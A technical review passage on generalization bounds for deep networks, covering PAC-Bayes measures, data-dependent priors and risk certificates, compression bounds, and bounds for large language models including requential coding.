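Jiang and colleagues tested a different PAC-Bayes measure from the 2017 bound. They divided the size of the weights by the largest amount of noise that kept the training error below 10%. They centered P at zero and did not optimize Q, because optimizing it for thousands of networks would have taken too much computing power.

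Jiang and colleagues also tried to separate causes from correlations. They held at most two settings fixed and calculated how much a measure's ranking of two networks reduced uncertainty about which had the larger generalization gap. For the best measure, the reduction was about 5% in the least favorable case. They describe their controlled correlation as only a "small step" toward finding causes.

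#### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because it can hide a flaw in a theory that predicts the effect of depth correctly in most networks but incorrectly in others. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one respect. They trained each configuration ten times, which gave 100 pairs of networks, and scored each measure by the share of pairs in which it predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise.

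The study covered 24 measures and about 1.6 million rankings. Each measure was wrong on every pair in at least one comparison.

This criterion is severe because one bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail it. But when only depth changed, many measures failed in most comparisons, though a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. One of these worked well when depth increased from 3 to 4 and failed completely when it increased from 4 to 5. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, even on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that predicted it well. The two studies used different networks, and most of those in Jiang and colleagues' study used dropout.

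Most measures correctly predicted that more training data reduces the generalization gap. Width was harder to test because it hardly affected the gap in these heavily overparametrized networks. Of 4,000 comparisons in which only width changed, 328 showed a difference larger than the noise.

#### Later tests

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, checked whether measures stay stable under changes that hardly affect the test error. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With few training examples, the path norm was about 100,000 after training with SGD and about 0.1 after training with Adam, another common optimizer. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm to at least 100,000, and the test error barely changed.

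The PAC-Bayes measure from Jiang and colleagues' study was much less sensitive to such choices, but it took nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors on these datasets are very different. Related PAC-Bayes measures typically did not change when Zhang and Louis corrupted some of the labels. The 2017 bound did differ between real and random labels, but only after a long search for a good Q. Its success on the randomization test therefore does not carry over to simpler measures based on the same theory.

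A bound that used distributions over functions instead of weights did better. Its posterior Q is the prior P restricted to the networks that fit all the training labels, so its complexity term depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits them. Zhang and Louis estimated this probability with a Gaussian process that approximates very wide networks. The bound was fairly close to the test error, ranked the three datasets correctly in their two-class versions, and rose smoothly as the share of corrupted labels increased.

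This bound is stable because it does not depend on the optimizer or the learning rate. For the same reason, it cannot predict whether changing either will help. It also does not capture any benefit a network gets from learning new features during training, because the Gaussian process keeps its features fixed.

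## What do tighter bounds with data-dependent priors show?

The KL divergence in the 2017 bound was far too large for the bound to match the network's measured error. A data-dependent prior makes the divergence much smaller by centering P on a network already trained on one part of the training data. The bound is then evaluated on the rest. The best bounds of this kind are within two percentage points of the error on test images. Researchers disagree about whether these bounds explain anything that a test-set bound does not.

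### Splitting the training data

The method has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on m0 of the m training examples, and center P on its weights.
2. Start Q at P and train it on all m examples by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound.
3. Compute the training error of Q and the bound on the other m − m0 examples only.

The result is valid because the theorem only requires P to be independent of the examples in the bound, and P was chosen without these m − m0 examples. P can depend on the first m0 examples in any way, and Q can depend on all m.

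Choosing the prior P with m0 of the m training examples reduces the bound's denominator from m to m − m0. If P uses half of the data, the KL divergence has to fall by more than half for the bound to improve.

Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed fitting the prior on data in 2006, and developed the idea further with Shiliang Sun in 2012. They applied it to kernel methods, a family that includes support vector machines. In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy tried to avoid splitting the data for neural networks. They fitted the prior on all the data with a noisy training method and added a correction for using the data twice. On the ten-class version of MNIST, their tightest bound was 21%, for a stochastic network with 12% test error. For a network with 6% test error, the bound was 65%.

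### Which prior is best?

If the training method is fixed, one can work out which prior gives the smallest KL divergence on average. Let P* be the average of Q over all the training sets that the data source could produce. Then for any P,

E_S[KL(Q‖P)] = E_S[KL(Q‖P*)] + KL(P*‖P).

The last term is zero if P = P* and positive otherwise, so P* is the best choice. John Langford and Avrim Blum used this argument in 2003 for predictors without training errors. Nobody can compute P* in practice, because it depends on the unknown data distribution.

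Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, showed that a prior fitted on part of the data can give a tighter bound than even P*, the average of Q over all training sets. Once m0 examples are set aside for the prior, the best prior is the average of Q over all training sets that contain those examples. The KL divergence between Q and this prior can be so much smaller that the bound improves, even though its denominator counts only the remaining examples.

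Their example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. A few input coordinates depend on the label and the rest are noise. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1) and by 1/t for the t-th example, so early examples count far more than late ones. The first 24 examples contribute about 98% of the variance that the noise coordinates add to the weights. A prior chosen without data cannot account for this noise, and the bound is above 100% even for P*. If P may depend on the first 24 examples, the bound is about 15%.

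Stochastic gradient descent also usually takes smaller steps as training goes on, so Dziugaite and colleagues used the example as a model of it. They then approximated the best prior for real networks. They kept the center of Q at the weights that training found, which the 2017 search did not do. On ten-class MNIST, their bound was 11%, compared with 46% for the best earlier bound.

### Certificates close to the test error

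In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) brought the bounds much closer to the test error. They call the value of such a bound a risk certificate. They fitted P on half of the data, using dropout because P otherwise overfitted easily, and trained Q with a tighter formula than the square-root form. The table shows their results on ten-class MNIST, with errors and certificates as percentages. A random prior is centered on random starting weights.

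| Network | Prior | KL divergence per example (nats) | Test error at the center of P | Test error of Q | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Random | 0.1383 | 87.92 | 9.21 | 31.55 |
| Fully connected | Fitted on half the data | 0.0010 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.79 |
| Convolutional | Random | 0.1039 | 94.78 | 5.13 | 21.65 |
| Convolutional | Fitted on half the data | 0.0001 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.55 |

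For the convolutional network, the certificate fell from 21.65% to 1.55%. The stochastic network also became more accurate, because Q no longer had to stay close to random weights.

On CIFAR-10, the best certificate was 16.7%, for a 15-layer convolutional network with about 13 million weights. Its prior P was trained on 70% of the data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, ran the same method on CIFAR-10 without a data-dependent prior and got 90.0%, which is no better than random guessing. The drop from 90.0% to 16.7% is therefore due almost entirely to the first step, the ordinary training of P.

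### The objection that nothing is left to bound

In both MNIST rows with a fitted prior, Q has the same test error as the center of P, to the precision shown. The second step, the only one the KL divergence measures, did not improve the predictions. Lotfi and colleagues object that a PAC-Bayes bound constrains only the change from P to Q, so it neither limits nor explains what the network learned while P was being fitted. If all the learning happens in that first step, the KL divergence goes to zero and the bound becomes a test-set bound on P.

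The formulas show this directly. Let n be the number of examples in the bound. If Q equals P, the theorem reduces to

kl(R̂(P)‖R(P)) ≤ ln(2√n/δ)/n.

The kl form of the test-set bound, also called the Chernoff bound, has ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ), which makes it slightly tighter. For an error of 1.04% on 30,000 images and δ = 0.035, the PAC-Bayes bound is 1.31% and the Chernoff bound is 1.20%. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) derived a limit on how tight a large family of PAC-Bayes bounds can be. When Q equals P, that limit is the Chernoff bound.

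Lotfi and colleagues tested the objection by training a network on a small part of the data and applying a simple test-set bound to it, with no KL term. The resulting bound was at least as tight as published bounds with data-dependent priors. They saw the same effect in their own method, which measures complexity by the length of compressed code. With a data-dependent prior, the method gave an error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10, but it chose a very short code even when the data were not simple, because the prior had already been fitted to them.

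They add that only a bound with a data-independent prior corresponds to a code for the whole training set. In Hinton and van Camp's scheme, the sender and receiver agree on P before any labels are sent. If P was fitted on half of the labels, a receiver who already has P must have received those labels some other way.

Q can learn more in the second step, but the certificate then gets worse. The table shows this for the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, with P fitted on 70% of the data and Q trained with four objectives.

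| Objective for training Q | KL divergence per example (nats) | Test error of Q (%) | Certificate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root form | 0.0003 | 14.75 | 16.67 |
| Tighter quadratic form | 0.0028 | 14.63 | 18.06 |
| Linear form with adjustable λ | 0.0133 | 14.37 | 21.21 |
| Average loss plus a down-weighted KL term | 0.4795 | 14.13 | 55.72 |

The network at the center of P had a test error of 14.90%, and an ordinary network trained on nearly all the data had 14.13%. The last objective recovers the full benefit of the extra data, but its certificate is useless in practice. The objective with the best certificate gains only 0.15 points over P.

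### Thirteen of fourteen

In 14 cases, Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared a published certificate with a test-set bound on the network at the center of the prior. The test-set bound was lower in 13 of them. Eight cases come from the 2020 paper and six from *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), which extended the method to more datasets. The table shows six of the 14 cases, with values in percent.

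| Case | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound | Test error of the prior's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| Mammography | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Electricity | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.55 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, P fitted on 50% | 29.0 | 25.8 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, P fitted on 70% | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.9 |

The exception is Electricity, where training Q on the remaining data apparently lowered the error by more than the KL and confidence terms added to the bound. Among the other 13, the test-set bound was 0.2 to 4.6 percentage points lower.

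The comparison has two small flaws. The test-set bounds substitute the error on the separate test set for the error on the examples that P did not use. For CIFAR-10, they also assume 30,000 or 18,000 such examples, although a training set of 50,000 images leaves 25,000 or 15,000. Correcting these counts raises the six CIFAR-10 bounds by less than 0.1 points and changes none of the results.

The test-set bound holds for a single deterministic network, while the certificate holds for a stochastic one. This is another advantage of the test-set bound for most users, since they would use the deterministic network.

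PAC-Bayes theory does not require this reduction to a test-set bound. In the earlier example with two predictors, the PAC-Bayes bound on the Gibbs posterior is far below the prior's average error, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that no test-set bound on that prior could do as well. Most of the improvement in that example comes from moving from the prior P to the posterior Q. For deep networks, priors that leave so much of the improvement to this step have given much weaker certificates.

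### The case for self-certified learning

Defenders of the method instead value it for using all the available data both to train a predictor and to produce a tight certificate for it. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) calls learning methods that do this self-certified. With a data-dependent prior, every example contributes to training Q, whereas a test-set bound withholds some examples, which matters most when data are scarce. The certificate can also replace a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate. In the 2020 paper, certificates and test errors rose together across more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST.

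The 2021 paper tested this on four datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples and deleted up to 98% of each. The usual approach trained an ordinary network on 90% of the remaining data and computed a test-set bound on the other 10%. The self-certified approach trained on all the remaining data and used 50% to 80% of it to fit P. When at least 75% of the data had been deleted, the PAC-Bayes certificates were clearly tighter than the test-set bounds. On the two smallest datasets, the test-set bounds reached 70% to 80%, while the certificates stayed below 20% and 50%, respectively.

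Much of this difference comes from the number of examples in each bound. With 98% of Spambase deleted, 92 examples remain, and a tenth of them makes a test set of nine. Even with no errors on those nine, a test-set bound at δ = 0.035 is 31%. A PAC-Bayes certificate with P fitted on half of the data uses the other 46 examples. With no errors on 46 examples, a test-set bound would be 7%, while a PAC-Bayes bound with zero KL divergence would be about 13% at the paper's δ of 0.025. Picard-Weibel and colleagues gave both bounds the same split, and the PAC-Bayes advantage disappeared in all but one of their cases, although their datasets were much larger.

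Foong and colleagues studied datasets of about 30 examples in artificial one-dimensional problems, where they could optimize both the prior and the form of the bound. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with Chernoff bounds, but the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to differences in the data and training methods.

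Using all the data also helps less than it might seem to. When P used half of CIFAR-10, the 15-layer Q with the best certificate had a test error of 16.9%, against 14.1% for ordinary training. Q had access to the other half but learned little from it, because moving away from P would have raised the KL divergence. The method also requires more computation, since Q has twice as many parameters as an ordinary network and computing the certificate requires sampling many networks.

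### Better formulas without a fitted prior

Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, two of the researchers who introduced data-dependent priors, have since stopped relying on them for harder problems. In García-Pérez et al. (2025), they and their coauthors write that on tasks such as CIFAR-10 the approach becomes equivalent to a train-test split with added complexity. They therefore kept random priors and tried to tighten the bound itself, deriving two new explicit formulas and a way to follow the gradient of the exact kl bound during training. They also adjusted the objective to target the error rate instead of the smooth loss that usually replaces it.

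On MNIST, training with one of the new formulas lowered the certificate of a fully connected network from 42.5% to 33.5%. But when the weight of the KL term was also tuned, the old and new formulas all gave 31.5%, close to the 31.55% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported for the same kind of network. On CIFAR-10, the new methods gave certificates of 74% to 76% for small convolutional networks, and the best of these networks had 9,946 weights, fewer than the number of training images. A compression bound had already reached 58.2% in 2022. For larger networks, the certificates were vacuous and training left Q at P. Sharper formulas have therefore gained little compared with the 20 points that a fitted prior gains on MNIST.

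### What the certificate covers

PAC-Bayes bounds with data-dependent priors give valid and often tight upper limits on the risk of stochastic networks, including those with millions of weights, without a separate test set. They do not explain why a network fitted to the part of the data used for the prior predicts the rest well, which accounts for nearly all the generalization.

In the 2017 bound, the KL divergence itself distinguished random labels from real ones. With a data-dependent prior, it may not. Suppose P is fitted on half of a ten-class dataset with random labels. The network at its center misclassifies about 90% of the other half. If Q stays near P, the KL divergence is close to zero, as it is for real labels, and the certificate is close to 90%. The bound still distinguishes the two cases, but only through the errors on examples not used to fit P, as in a test-set bound.

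## Does the compressibility of trained networks explain why they generalize?

If the prior P is fitted on half of the training data, the KL divergence is almost zero and explains little about why the network generalizes. Compression bounds avoid this problem because their prior does not depend on the training data. Their KL divergence is the length of a code that reproduces the network. If a network with many thousands of weights can be compressed to a few hundred bytes and still makes few training errors, the bound on its risk is low. Since 2018, researchers have used such bounds to argue that networks generalize because training finds solutions with short descriptions.

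### From code length to risk

A code gives each network a string of bits from which a receiver can rebuild it. Suppose that no network's string is the beginning of another's, so the receiver always knows where a string ends. Now toss a fair coin over and over. The tosses begin with the string of network h with probability 2^(−ℓ(h)), where ℓ(h) is the string's length in bits. The tosses can begin with only one network's string, so these probabilities add up to some number Z that is at most 1. Dividing by Z turns them into a prior:

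P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)) / Z.

Let Q put all its probability on the trained network h. The KL divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), which is at most ℓ(h)·ln 2. With the square-root form of the theorem, this gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ℓ(h)·ln 2 + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

The bound holds for a deterministic network because this P, unlike a continuous prior, gives a positive probability to every network that has a code. If the code spends 32 bits on each weight, the bound reduces to the finite-class bound. A better bound requires a code that is fixed before seeing the data and assigns short strings to the networks that training produces.

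In their 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network for ten-class MNIST to 0.38 KB. At 8,192 bits per KB, this is about 3,110 bits, or 2,160 nats. Their strings are not self-delimiting, so the length has to be encoded as well, which adds 2·ln(3,110), or about 16 nats. With m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 9 nats, and the bound on the generalization gap is

√( (2,160 + 16 + 9) / 120,000 ) ≈ 13.5 percentage points.

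However, the bound they report, which includes the training error, is only 11.6%. They used a version of Catoni's bound, which is close to the exact kl form and much tighter when errors are rare. For a network of this size, the exact form gives 3.6% with no training errors and 11.6% if the compressed network misclassifies about 4% of the training images.

### The first compression bounds

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, looked for a property of trained networks that makes short codes possible. They injected noise into one layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the noise faded quickly as it passed through the later layers. The later layers also dampen most of the error from compressing a layer's weights, so one can replace the weight matrix with a smaller set of numbers, its projections onto fixed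 random matrices.

For the later layers, which hold most of the network's weights, the method needs only 1% to 3% as many numbers as those layers have weights. It fails for some earlier layers, one of which needs about 3.5 million numbers, six times its number of weights and 70 times the number of training images. These counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The resulting bound was far better than earlier bounds based on the size of the weights, but it was still vacuous.

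Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed networks with the tools engineers use to fit them onto phones. They pruned the network, setting most of its weights to zero, then rounded the remaining weights to a few shared values and encoded these values and the positions of the nonzero weights. They also added noise to the nonzero weights, which shortens the effective code for the same reason as in Hinton and van Camp's bits-back scheme. Because of this noise, the final guarantee is for a stochastic network.

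On MNIST, they kept 1.5% of the 431,000 weights of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. The code took 8.1 KB, the noise reduced this to an effective 6.2 KB, and the resulting bound on the error was 46%. On ImageNet, they compressed a small network designed for mobile devices to an effective 350 KB, or about 1.55 nats per training image. The network misclassified 35% of the training images, and the bound was 96.5%. That is barely below the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes, but it was the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet.

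Zhou and colleagues also estimated that the bound would be close to the true error if a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy could be compressed further, to an effective size of 30 KB. For such a network, the exact kl form of the bound gives an error of about 32%.

### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues did not compress a network after training. They restricted the training itself so that the result would have a short code:

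1. Use a fixed random seed to generate starting weights w0 and a random matrix A. Set the network's weights to w0 + A·v and train only the vector v. On MNIST, v had 1,000 entries, and on CIFAR-10 it had 3,500.
2. Round each entry of v to the nearest of a few shared values, seven for both datasets. Continue training, adjusting the entries and the shared values together.
3. Record which shared value each entry takes with arithmetic coding, a method that spends fewer bits on common values than on rare ones.
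4. Repeat this for several lengths of v, learning rates and numbers of shared values, and keep the network with the lowest bound. Add the few bits that identify the chosen settings to its code.

The seed is part of the prior, so w0 and A take no bits to encode. On MNIST, an entry with seven possible values takes at most 2.8 bits, so all 1,000 entries take at most 2,810 bits. The list of shared values and their frequencies adds about 180 bits. Together these account for nearly all of the 3,110 bits.

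Pruning only helps if many weights can be zero. In a random subspace, all the weights can change, but only in combinations that a short vector can describe. To compare the two approaches, Lotfi and colleagues repeated their method with pruning in place of the random subspace. The table shows the bounds, in percent, all without a data-dependent prior.

| Dataset | Code length, subspace (KB) | Bound, subspace | Bound, pruning | Best earlier bound |
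|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 21.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 | 32.8 | 54.9 | 46.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 58.2 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 | 94.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet | 46.3 | 93.5 | – | 96.5 |

The code lengths and bounds together show roughly how well the compressed networks fit the training data. With a 1.2 KB code and 50,000 images, the exact kl form gives a bound of 58.2% only if the compressed network misclassifies about a third of the CIFAR-10 training images. On ImageNet, the training error is nearly three quarters. The ImageNet code is not much longer than the 30 KB that Zhou and colleagues hoped for, but the compressed network fits the data far worse than theirs did.

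This limits what the bounds can explain. Zhang and colleagues' puzzle was about networks that fit every CIFAR-10 training image and still predict well. The bound for CIFAR-10 holds for a different network, which cannot fit many of those images because its weights can move in only 3,500 directions. The bound implies that a large part of what can be learned from CIFAR-10 fits into about a kilobyte. It does not limit the risk of an ordinary network with zero training error unless someone shows that the two networks make similar predictions on new images. Arora and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation of their own bound, which Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues later extended to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021).

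### Removing structure from the data

Lotfi and colleagues were less interested in tight bounds than in showing that compressibility alone can explain many facts about generalization. If it can, changes to the data that make a network generalize worse should also make its compressed description longer.

They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network, each with about 500,000 weights, on three versions of CIFAR-10:

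- On the original images, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the lower bound. It also generalizes better in practice.
- With shuffled pixels, the convolutional network became much less compressible, and its bound was worse than that of the fully connected network. Convolutional networks rely on neighboring pixels being related, which shuffling destroys. Fully connected networks treat all pixels alike, so the shuffling did not affect them.
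- With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% for both networks, whatever the length of v.

They ran a similar test comparing a network whose architecture builds in symmetry under eight rotations with an ordinary network of nearly the same size, about 1.45 million weights. On a set of 12,000 rotated digits, the symmetric network was more compressible and its generalization bound was lower. On ordinary MNIST, where digits are upright, the advantage disappeared.

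These results support the compression account better than the randomization test alone does. A network has a short code only when its architecture suits the data, and the bound changes in the right direction when either one changes. The number of weights cannot explain these changes, since it is almost the same for the networks in each comparison.

The result for shuffled labels holds whatever compression method is used. The labels of 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits, or 20.3 KB. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) strings of k bits or fewer, so only a tiny fraction of all possible labelings have a code much shorter than 166,000 bits. A network that fits all the labels encodes them, because anyone with the images can run the network to recover the labels. If the labels are random, the network's code therefore almost certainly takes at least about 166,000 bits, or 2.3 nats per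 image. At zero training error, the exact bound is then at least 1 − e^(−2.3), or 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

Zhou and colleagues proved a more general version. If a network overfits, it errs less often on its training images than on new ones, so its errors help reveal which images it was trained on. Its weights must therefore contain information about the training set, which sets a minimum average code length. But mild compressibility does not indicate that a network generalizes. Zhou and colleagues trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels, and they could remove half of the weights from every network with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they pruned further, the networks trained on more random labels lost accuracy faster.

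### The wrong prediction about size

One test by Lotfi and colleagues counts against the compression account. They varied the width of their convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and computed the bound at each width. Larger networks had higher compression ratios, but their total code length still increased slowly with width. The bound was lowest for a network with only slightly more weights than training images. Wider networks usually generalize better, so the bound failed to predict the behavior that made overparametrized networks puzzling.

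They also measured how many bits it takes to send the training labels, including the network's code and the corrections for its errors. The best network compressed the labels from 20.3 KB to 8.6 KB, and it was larger than the network with the lowest bound. Their bound did reproduce double descent, in which the test error rises as networks get wider and then falls again, but only when they fixed the length of v at 35,000. They expected the bound to rise again for even wider networks.

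The failure may be due to the code used rather than the idea that compressibility explains generalization, since any particular code gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. Lotfi and colleagues suggested that better compression methods might show that larger networks are more compressible than small ones.

### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that guesses uniformly among V possible tokens has a loss of ln V, or about 10.8 nats for V = 50,000. A bound on the loss is vacuous if it is no lower than ln V.

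The standard theorem assumes independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples and gave the first non-vacuous bounds for the pretraining of language models. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, the bounds required extreme compression, and the resulting models, small variants of GPT-2, wrote ungrammatical text.

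Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token. At each position in the training text, compare the model's loss on the actual next token with its expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text. For a model fixed in advance, the difference is zero on average, whatever came before. Sequences of such differences concentrate around zero almost as independent ones do, so the coin-toss argument still works, with m equal to the number of tokens. With the prior based on code length, this gives

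average expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ·√( (ℓ(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where Δ is the range of the loss. The loss of a language model has no upper limit, so they mix its predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which provides one.

With trillions of tokens, the code can be much longer. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues computed bounds on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens for published versions of Meta's LLaMA models, with weights rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits. For the version with 70 billion weights at 2 bits each, the square root in the bound is about 0.20. If uniform guessing makes up 10% of the prediction, Δ is about 18 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the complexity term is about 3.6 bits per token. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15 bits per token, so the bound is non-vacuous for a model that writes good text.

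The bound covers only new tokens that follow texts in the training set, so it is narrower than a bound on risk, which would also cover tokens that follow new texts. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that the bounded quantity is still informative because many different tokens could follow most texts. For GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this quantity had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks.

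They also found that compression erases memorized facts sooner than the ability to recognize patterns. This fits the view that the parts of a network's knowledge that generalize are those that take few bits to store.

#### Compute-optimal models

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied how such bounds change as models grow. The models they considered were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. They also tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token, which makes the main term proportional to the code length per token instead of its square root.

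Let C be the code length per token in nats. With 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C = 3·ln 2/20, or about 0.10. The table shows the four terms that the bound adds to the training loss. The last two rows use typical values from Finzi and colleagues.

| Term | Size (nats per token) | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V, for the code length | 1.1 | None at a fixed number of bits per weight |
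| √(2C), for mixing in uniform guessing | 0.5 | None at a fixed number of bits per weight |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 | Falls |
| Loss of accuracy from rounding the weights | 0.1 | Falls |

The total is about 1.7 nats, on top of a training loss of about 2 nats. The two terms that fall as models grow make up less than a tenth of the total, so most of the bound stays the same unless larger models also need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues presented evidence that they do, but it relied on an estimate of the information in the weights, not the length of an actual code.

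### Requential coding

Rounding weights gives a code whose length grows with the number of weights, however little the model has learned. A billion-weight model trained on three sentences must have a short description, since anyone could recreate it from the same starting weights by repeating the training. But its rounded weights would take hundreds of megabytes to store.

An alternative is to encode the training data and let the receiver repeat the training. In prequential coding, the sender and the receiver start with identical copies of a model. The sender encodes each batch of data using the model's current predictions, and then both train their copies on it. The length of the code is the total training loss. This length doesn't depend on the number of weights, but much of the code describes unpredictable details of the text from which the model learns nothing.

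Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, removed this waste by not sending the real data. Their method uses two models. The student is the model to be encoded. The teacher, which only the sender has, trains on real data and usually has the same architecture as the student.

1. The sender and the receiver agree on the student's starting weights, its training procedure and a random seed.
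2. Both use the seed to draw the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student's own predictions.
3. The sender picks one candidate, using a rule that makes the picked batch follow the same distribution as a batch drawn from the teacher. The sender transmits only its number.
4. Both train their copies of the student on this batch, so the copies stay identical. Then they return to step 2.

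At the end, the receiver has the trained student without ever having seen the teacher or the real data.

The number in step 3 takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits on average, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over batches, plus a small overhead. If the two models agree, the first candidate works and the message is almost empty. Suppose the student predicts heads with probability 50% and the teacher with 75%. Sending a particular toss drawn from the teacher takes 0.81 bits, but sending some toss that follows the teacher's distribution takes about 0.19 bits when many are encoded together. The receiver doesn't get the original toss, but any typical one works as well for training the student.

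The length of the whole code is roughly the sum of these divergences over training. To keep it short, Qiu and colleagues averaged the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. They also occasionally reset the teacher to the student's weights and trained it on real data until it regained its previous loss. On three datasets, the code per token was one to two orders of magnitude shorter than with prequential coding. For models with 100 million weights, the total was below 4 bits per weight.

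Nobody has sent a model of this size in this way. The number of candidates the sender must examine grows exponentially with the divergence, so large batches are impossible in practice. Qiu and colleagues instead drew the student's training batches directly from the teacher, which gives the same distribution, and added up the divergences. A generalization bound only requires that the code exist, and they proved that its actual length is close to the calculated length. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimated that the two lengths differ by less than 1% with 99% probability.

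#### Larger models, shorter codes

With this code, the effect of model size reverses. Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same data and found that the number of bits needed to reach a given loss fell as the number of weights rose by a factor of about 100. Combining the predictions of up to eight models also reduced the number of bits needed to match a single model's loss, although it increased the number of weights up to eightfold.

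They trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million weights on 2 billion characters each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that they split into single characters. As the models grew, the bound on the loss also fell, from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character, and the test loss fell with it. Random guessing among 96 characters has a loss of 4.56 nats.

They then increased the data along with the model, at 20 tokens per weight. At 247 million weights, the bound on the gap was 0.26 nats. With an ideal code of 4 bits per weight, the same formula gives at least 1.16 nats, even if rounding the weights did no harm. A bound of 0.26 nats corresponds to less than half a bit per weight. No rounding method could match this, because a code that stores each weight separately needs at least one bit per weight.

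The code length per weight also fell as a power of model size. If the trend fitted to the five largest models continues, the bound on the generalization gap will approach zero as models grow.

It is less clear whether the larger models are simpler. Training a model produces its prequential code, and a larger model takes more computation to train. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the larger models' advantage and that small models could probably be compressed further using larger ones. The measured code lengths are upper bounds for both small and large models, so a better method of compressing small models could narrow or remove the difference.

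The code also distinguishes learning from memorizing. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the code grew faster, and the bound was lowest after about one pass. They also trained for a single pass on 5 billion tokens of different kinds. Random strings and endlessly repeating strings both led to short codes, images to longer ones and text to the longest. Random strings contain the most information in the usual sense, but a model that sees them only once learns almost nothing from them.

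#### A different regime

These results leave part of the original puzzle unexplained, because none of these language models is overparametrized if we count tokens as training examples. Models with 20 training tokens per weight are far from it, and even the largest model trained on 2 billion characters had eight characters per weight. If we count documents instead, modern language models are overparametrized. Finzi and colleagues note that they have hundreds of times more weights than training documents.

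They also can't reach a training loss near zero, because text is partly unpredictable and they see each passage only once. Each batch is new to the model when it arrives, so the training loss is already a good estimate of the loss on new text. Finzi and colleagues describe the observed generalization gap as extremely small, and the bounds explain why it does not grow with model size. In the 2016 experiments, by contrast, networks trained on the same images repeatedly until they fit all of them. Qiu and colleagues' experiment with repeated data is closer to that situation, and the bound in that experiment got worse with each additional pass.

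### Encoding only an update

The code becomes even shorter if the receiver already has a related model. Lotfi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and encoded only the changes that training on CIFAR-10 made to its weights. The code took 1.0 KB, slightly less than before, but described a much more accurate network, and the bound fell from 58.2% to 35.1%. The code does not include the ImageNet training, so the bound does not explain what the network learned from it.

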